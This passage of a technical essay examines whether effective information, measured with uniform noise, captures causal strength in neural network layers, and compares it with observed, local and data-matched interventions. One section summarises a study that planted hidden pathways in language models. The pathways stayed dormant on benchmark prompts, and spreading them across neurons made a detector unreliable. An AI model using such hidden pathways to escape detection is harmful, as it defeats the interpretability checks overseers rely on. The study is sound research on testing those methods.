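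The uniform distribution isn't the only one that is independent of the data. If we always gave the first state half of the probability and divided the rest among the others, effective information would still depend only on the transition matrix. But renumbering the states would change it. A rule that uses neither the data nor the mechanism, and gives the same answer however the states are numbered, must assign them all the same probability. This is the best argument for uniform inputs, but it assumes an agreed list of states, which exists for binary units and not for continuous ones.

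A second argument is that causal claims concern what would have happened otherwise, so the alternatives should count as much as the states that occur. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) gives the example of a gate that copies its own state. If the gate is always on, recordings can't show what happens when it is off. Giving both states equal weight shows that being on now is sufficient and necessary for being on at the next step.

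The third argument is the comparison with a randomised trial, which supports independent inputs but not equally likely ones.

### Factual and potential influence

Janzing and colleagues distinguish factual from potential influence when an effect has only one cause. Factual influence is the dependence that actually occurs, measured by mutual information under the natural input distribution. Potential influence is the strongest dependence the mechanism could produce, measured by channel capacity.

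They prefer the factual kind for two reasons. Capacity can depend on inputs that rarely or never occur, whose effects are hard to estimate from sparse data. Mutual information also better reflects how much commonly observed changes in the cause influence the effect. The first reason matters little for an artificial network, because an experimenter can produce any input state. The second applies fully to a researcher who wants to know what a layer does on real images.

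EI is conceptually between the two, but its value does not always fall between theirs. Like capacity, it includes states that never occur, but it averages over all the states instead of taking a maximum. A unit with 20 binary inputs that turns on for only one of their 1,048,576 joint states has a capacity of 1 bit, because a sender could use that state half of the time. Its EI is about 0.00002 bits.

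Hoel connects EI to capacity through causal capacity, the largest EI of any permitted model of a system. A model may group several states into one or leave some out, and it gives equal weight to the states it keeps. Choosing a different model therefore changes the weights on the original states.

In one of Hoel's examples, six of eight states lead at random to any of the eight, and the other two always lead to themselves. Hoel gives the first two values in the table, and the other two follow from the same transition matrix:

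| Intervention distribution | Weight on the six random states together | Weight on each reliable state | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all eight states | 75% | 12.5% | 0.63 bits |
| Uniform over the two reliable states | 0% | 50% | 1 bit |
| Uniform over three states, with the six random ones grouped | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.21 bits |
| The distribution that achieves channel capacity | 21.1% | 39.5% | 1.25 bits |

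Causal capacity can't exceed channel capacity, but Hoel argues that it comes closer as the modeller gains more ways to group and omit states. If the transition matrix is symmetric, meaning its rows are rearrangements of one another and so are its columns, uniform inputs over the original states already achieve channel capacity.

The capacity of a noiseless layer is log₂ of the number of different outputs it can produce. Uniform inputs achieve this capacity only if every output comes from the same number of input states, which is true of an XOR gate but not of an AND gate or most network layers.

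Capacity would be an alternative to EI that needs no assumption about how often each state occurs, but it discards much of what distinguishes one mechanism from another. For example, any noiseless binary unit that can turn both on and off has a capacity of 1 bit, whatever its threshold.

### Observed and uniform interventions

Comolatti and Hoel compare the uniform distribution with the observed distribution, which weights each state by how often the system visits it in the long run, and with a local distribution, which covers only states close to the actual one.

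Their argument against the observed distribution uses a cycle of copy gates, each of which takes the state of the gate before it. If all the gates are in the same state, nothing changes, and the observed distribution shows no causation even though every gate controls the next. With three gates, the whole cycle has an EI of 3 bits from one step to the next. The mutual information under the observed distribution is 0 if all the gates are initially off, but log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits if only one is initially on, because the cycle then rotates through three states.

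This example shows only that a distribution can miss a cause if it leaves out states, not that every state must have the same weight.

Comolatti and Hoel acknowledge that the uniform distribution can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose someone asks a friend to water a plant, the friend doesn't do it, and the plant dies. The plant would have lived if the friend had watered it, but it would also have lived if the Queen of England had. If both possibilities count equally, the Queen's failure to water the plant caused its death just as much as the friend's did.

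They reply that the uniform distribution works well when the model contains only sensible possibilities, as with a set of connected logic gates or neurons. This reply only partly works for a network layer. The architecture limits the variables to relevant units, which excludes anything like the Queen, but it doesn't limit the joint states of those units to plausible ones. In the digit classifier with ten binary units in its last hidden layer, for example, only about ten of the 1,024 patterns were common.

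### Averages over artificial inputs

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, criticise Hoel's theory of emergence, but several of their points also concern EI as a measure of causal strength. They call the maximum-entropy distribution an artificial addition to the analysis of a natural system. They consider it an empirical question whether the distribution has any relevance to that system.

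Hoel anticipated the complaint that an experimenter imposes the distribution. He replied that nature may drive a system with regular patterns of input, some of which may match the intervention distribution of a particular model. Eberhardt and Lee answer that this makes the theory one of potential emergence, since a system need not receive the inputs that would make full use of its mechanism. A layer's EI likewise measures a kind of potential influence.

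Another objection is that an intervention on a grouped state can be ambiguous. Total cholesterol consists of two kinds, and if these had opposite effects on heart disease, the effect of changing the total would depend on the mixture. Hoel's theory averages the underlying states equally, which Eberhardt and Lee consider arbitrary. Binned activations have the same problem when a threshold falls inside a bin, because the transition matrix then depends on how often each value in the bin occurs. The claim that EI depends on the mechanism alone therefore holds only if all the values in a bin have the same effect or there is an agreed distribution within each bin.

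They also show that, in Hoel's theory, simplifying a system and then following it for two steps can give a different result from following it for two steps and then simplifying it. They trace this to the uniform input distribution, which generally differs from the distribution the system produces after the first step.

When EI is measured with uniform inputs, two layers can each have causal strength while the chain they form has none. Suppose each layer has four states and maps states 0 and 1 to 0 and states 2 and 3 to 1. Each layer then has an EI of 1 bit. But the first layer's output is always 0 or 1, and the second layer maps both to 0, so the EI of the whole chain is zero. The second layer's 1 bit comes from distinguishing states 0 and 1 from states 2 and 3, and the first layer can never produce states 2 or 3.

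A defender of EI can accept this result, because EI measures what each layer can do when an experimenter controls it directly. But the result does mean that we can't infer a network's causal strength from the EI of its layers.

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that EI is causal only in the interventionist sense. It measures how well an arbitrary intervention predicts what a system will do next, so it is a guide to causal explanation, not a measure of causal power. Dewhurst's evidence is that grouping states can raise EI even though it changes only the description of the system.

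This objection matters more for theories of emergence than for neural networks. Someone who overwrites a layer's activations to see how the next layer responds doesn't need a deeper notion of causal power. But Dewhurst's point about descriptions still applies, since a researcher can change a layer's EI by binning its activations differently.

### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel replaced EI as the basis of the theory of causal emergence in a 2025 preprint, which was published in a journal in January 2026. The published version lists the uniform distribution among the background assumptions that had drawn criticism. The new theory compares descriptions of a system by their effectiveness, which leaves out EI's size term, or by a similar combination of sufficiency and necessity.

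One of Hoel's examples has eight states in two groups of four. At first, every state leads at random to a member of its own group. The detailed description has an EI of 1 bit, and so does a description with just the two groups, so there is no emergence under the older theory. Without the size term, the value rises from 1/3 for the detailed description to 1 for the coarse one, because the coarse description is perfectly reliable.

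Hoel still recommends the uniform distribution, but for a different reason. If the weights given to states at a coarse scale had to follow from those at a finer scale, the strength of the connection between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains. Weighting the states equally at each scale avoids this.

However, the revised theory doesn't require uniform inputs. Hoel shows that a coarse description can still have an advantage when both scales use the frequencies that the system produces, which answers the objection that causal emergence is an artefact of the uniform distribution. In Comolatti and Hoel's earlier tests with the observed distribution, EI was the only measure whose average emergence disappeared, because EI then equals ordinary mutual information, which grouping states can't increase.

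This robustness is less helpful for a network layer. It concerns whether a coarse description scores higher than a detailed one, but a researcher comparing layers needs the score itself. That score still depends on the inputs, as it did for the four-state system M₂, even without the size term.

### Activations that a network never reaches

Uniform, independent noise rarely resembles the activity of a trained network. If each of 25 units uses only half of its range on real data, a uniform sample falls within the used half of every unit about once in 34 million draws, so 10 million samples would probably include no such case. Correlations between the units make the combinations that occur on real data even rarer among the samples.

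Responses to these unnatural states can largely determine EI. In the layer with ten binary units and ten common patterns, suppose an output unit is off for all ten patterns but on for 512 of the other 1,014. Its EI is 1 bit, the maximum for a binary unit.

Research on interpretability has found related problems with much gentler interventions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common methods that alter or reconstruct a model's activations, and found that all three moved them away from their natural distribution. They distinguish harmless from pernicious cases. A change v to the activations h is harmless to the next weight matrix W if

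W(h + v) = Wh

because the change then has no effect on the weighted sums. It can be pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a route through the network that natural inputs don't use.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting such pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit had a threshold just above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produced, so it stayed inactive on all of them. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions, many of which aimed to change the model's answer, for instance from "he" to "she".

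One of the methods, distributed alignment search, looks for a direction in the activations that carries a particular variable. Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with planted pathways that pushed individual units out of their normal range. Between 81% and 100% of its successes depended mostly on those pathways, so the interventions gave the expected answer through a mechanism that the original model didn't have.

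Keeping each unit within its normal range doesn't solve the problem. In another version, Liu and Chen spread the planted signal over 128 existing neurons and kept each one within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual. A detector that looked for neurons outside their normal range became unreliable in the three larger models. EI has the same weakness, because limiting each unit's range doesn't rule out unusual combinations.

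Among unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the two Pythia models relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test of subject–verb agreement, which used a restricted version of the search. Neither study measured EI or injected uniform noise, so these percentages don't apply to EI. But their interventions start from natural activations and alter them, whereas uniform noise doesn't depend on natural activations.

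Grant and colleagues emphasise that the harm depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. EI covers every state by definition, so unnatural responses legitimately count towards its value. They become misleading when someone uses EI to describe how a trained network processes its data.

A new set of digit images may well produce new activations, but it will resemble the old images far more than it resembles random pixels. This weakens one reply Marrow and colleagues could make, that they want a measure that also covers data sets that don't yet exist.

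### Dependence on the scale of measurement

For a continuous unit, "every state equally likely" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale. Suppose an activation x lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit turns on when x exceeds 0.5. If x is uniform, the next unit is on half the time and EI is 1 bit. An experimenter could equally well describe the same activation by its square, u = x². The mechanism is unchanged, and its threshold is now u = 0.25. But if u is uniform, the next unit is on 75% of the time and EI is 0.811 bits.

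Network layers raise this problem directly, because a researcher can define the state of a sigmoid unit as its activation or as the weighted sum before the sigmoid function. The two determine each other exactly. Suppose the next unit turns on when the activation exceeds 0.9, which corresponds to a weighted sum of about 2.2:

| Uniform variable | How often the next unit is on | EI |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, from 0 to 1 | 10% | 0.469 bits |
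| Weighted sum, from −5 to 5 | 28% | 0.855 bits |

Marrow and colleagues use activations, which have a natural range for sigmoid units. The weighted sum is unbounded, so using it would also require choosing a range. Activations are therefore more convenient, but there is no causal reason to prefer them.

Chvykov and Hoel propose a geometric version of EI as a remedy. It weights each region of settings by how many distinct settings the experimenter can produce there, given the precision of the intervention. In the example with u = x², an error of fixed size in x becomes a larger error in u as x increases, and the weighting exactly compensates for the change of scale. This works for a physical dial, where the size of the user's errors can be measured. In software, the researcher has to choose the size of the error, and that choice would again determine the scale.

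Treating every number that a computer can store as equally likely doesn't solve the problem either. In the standard 32-bit format, fewer than 1% of the numbers between 0 and 1 are 0.5 or higher, so the unit with a threshold of 0.5 would have an EI of only about 0.07 bits. Binary units avoid the problem because each has just two states, and changing the scale doesn't alter the probabilities of those states.

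### Local and data-matched randomisation

One compromise is to draw each unit's activation from the values it takes on real data, independently of the other units. An experimenter can do this by recording a layer's activations and shuffling each unit's values separately across the examples. Like uniform noise, this removes the confounding between units. It also keeps every unit within its natural range, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a range for ReLU units. If the inputs remain unbinned, rescaling the activations doesn't affect the result, because the experimenter injects the same physical states under either scale.

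The drawback is that the result depends on the data set again. The combinations can also still be unnatural, as Grant and colleagues show. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the disc's edge, gives (r, r), which is √2 times as far from the centre and lies outside the disc. They prove that enough mixing of this kind always produces points outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

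Liu and Chen describe causal scrubbing, which tests explanations of a network by resampling its activations, as a way to keep tests on the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues list it among methods that deliberately depart from that distribution. Both descriptions can be right, because each resampled part can be natural even when the combination is not.

Comolatti and Hoel favour local interventions, which include only states within a certain distance of a starting state. For binary units, they measure distance by the number of units that differ. With a maximum distance of 1, local interventions around 001 set the system to 001, 101, 011 or 000, each with a probability of 1/4. In their 16-state model, most measures of causation responded to noise and degeneracy in much the same way under local, uniform and observed distributions. The system was small, though, and the agreement was in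 the general pattern rather than the values.

The layer that turns on only when both inputs are on shows how far the values can differ. In data set A, the first input is on half of the time and the second is always off. In data set B, the two inputs always agree and are on half of the time. The local values are averages over the states in each data set:

| How the experimenter chooses the inputs | Data set A | Data set B |
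|---|---|---|
| Complete states from the data | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Each unit separately from the data | 0 bits | 0.811 bits |
| At most one unit changed from a state in the data | 0.459 bits | 0.459 bits |
| Uniform over all four states (EI) | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |

Drawing each unit separately doesn't help with data set A, because the second input never turns on there. A local intervention turns it on, and so reveals an influence that doesn't appear in the data. In data set B, each unit is on half of the time, so drawing the units separately is the same as using the uniform distribution.

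Local interventions also stay closer to natural activity in larger layers. Changing at most one unit in each of ten patterns of ten binary units produces no more than 110 of the 1,024 possible states. But Comolatti and Hoel acknowledge that this approach leaves open how local an intervention must be. With continuous units, the size of a change also depends on whether it is measured in the weighted sum or the activation, since a small change in the weighted sum of a saturated sigmoid unit barely changes its activation.

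The best choice depends on what the researcher wants to measure. For a whole layer's influence on real data, sampling complete layer states from the data is enough in a plain feedforward network, and it never produces unnatural combinations of activations. For single connections, sampling each unit separately from the data removes the confounding and requires fewer arbitrary choices than uniform noise. Local interventions are suited to measuring how a layer would respond to small departures from its normal activity.

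The uniform distribution is easiest to defend for small layers of binary units, where the possible states are clear and an experimenter can test them all. For the continuous layers in the 2020 study, it is one convention among several. Marrow and colleagues used only uniform noise, so their experiments don't show whether EI would change in the same way during training with activations drawn from the data.
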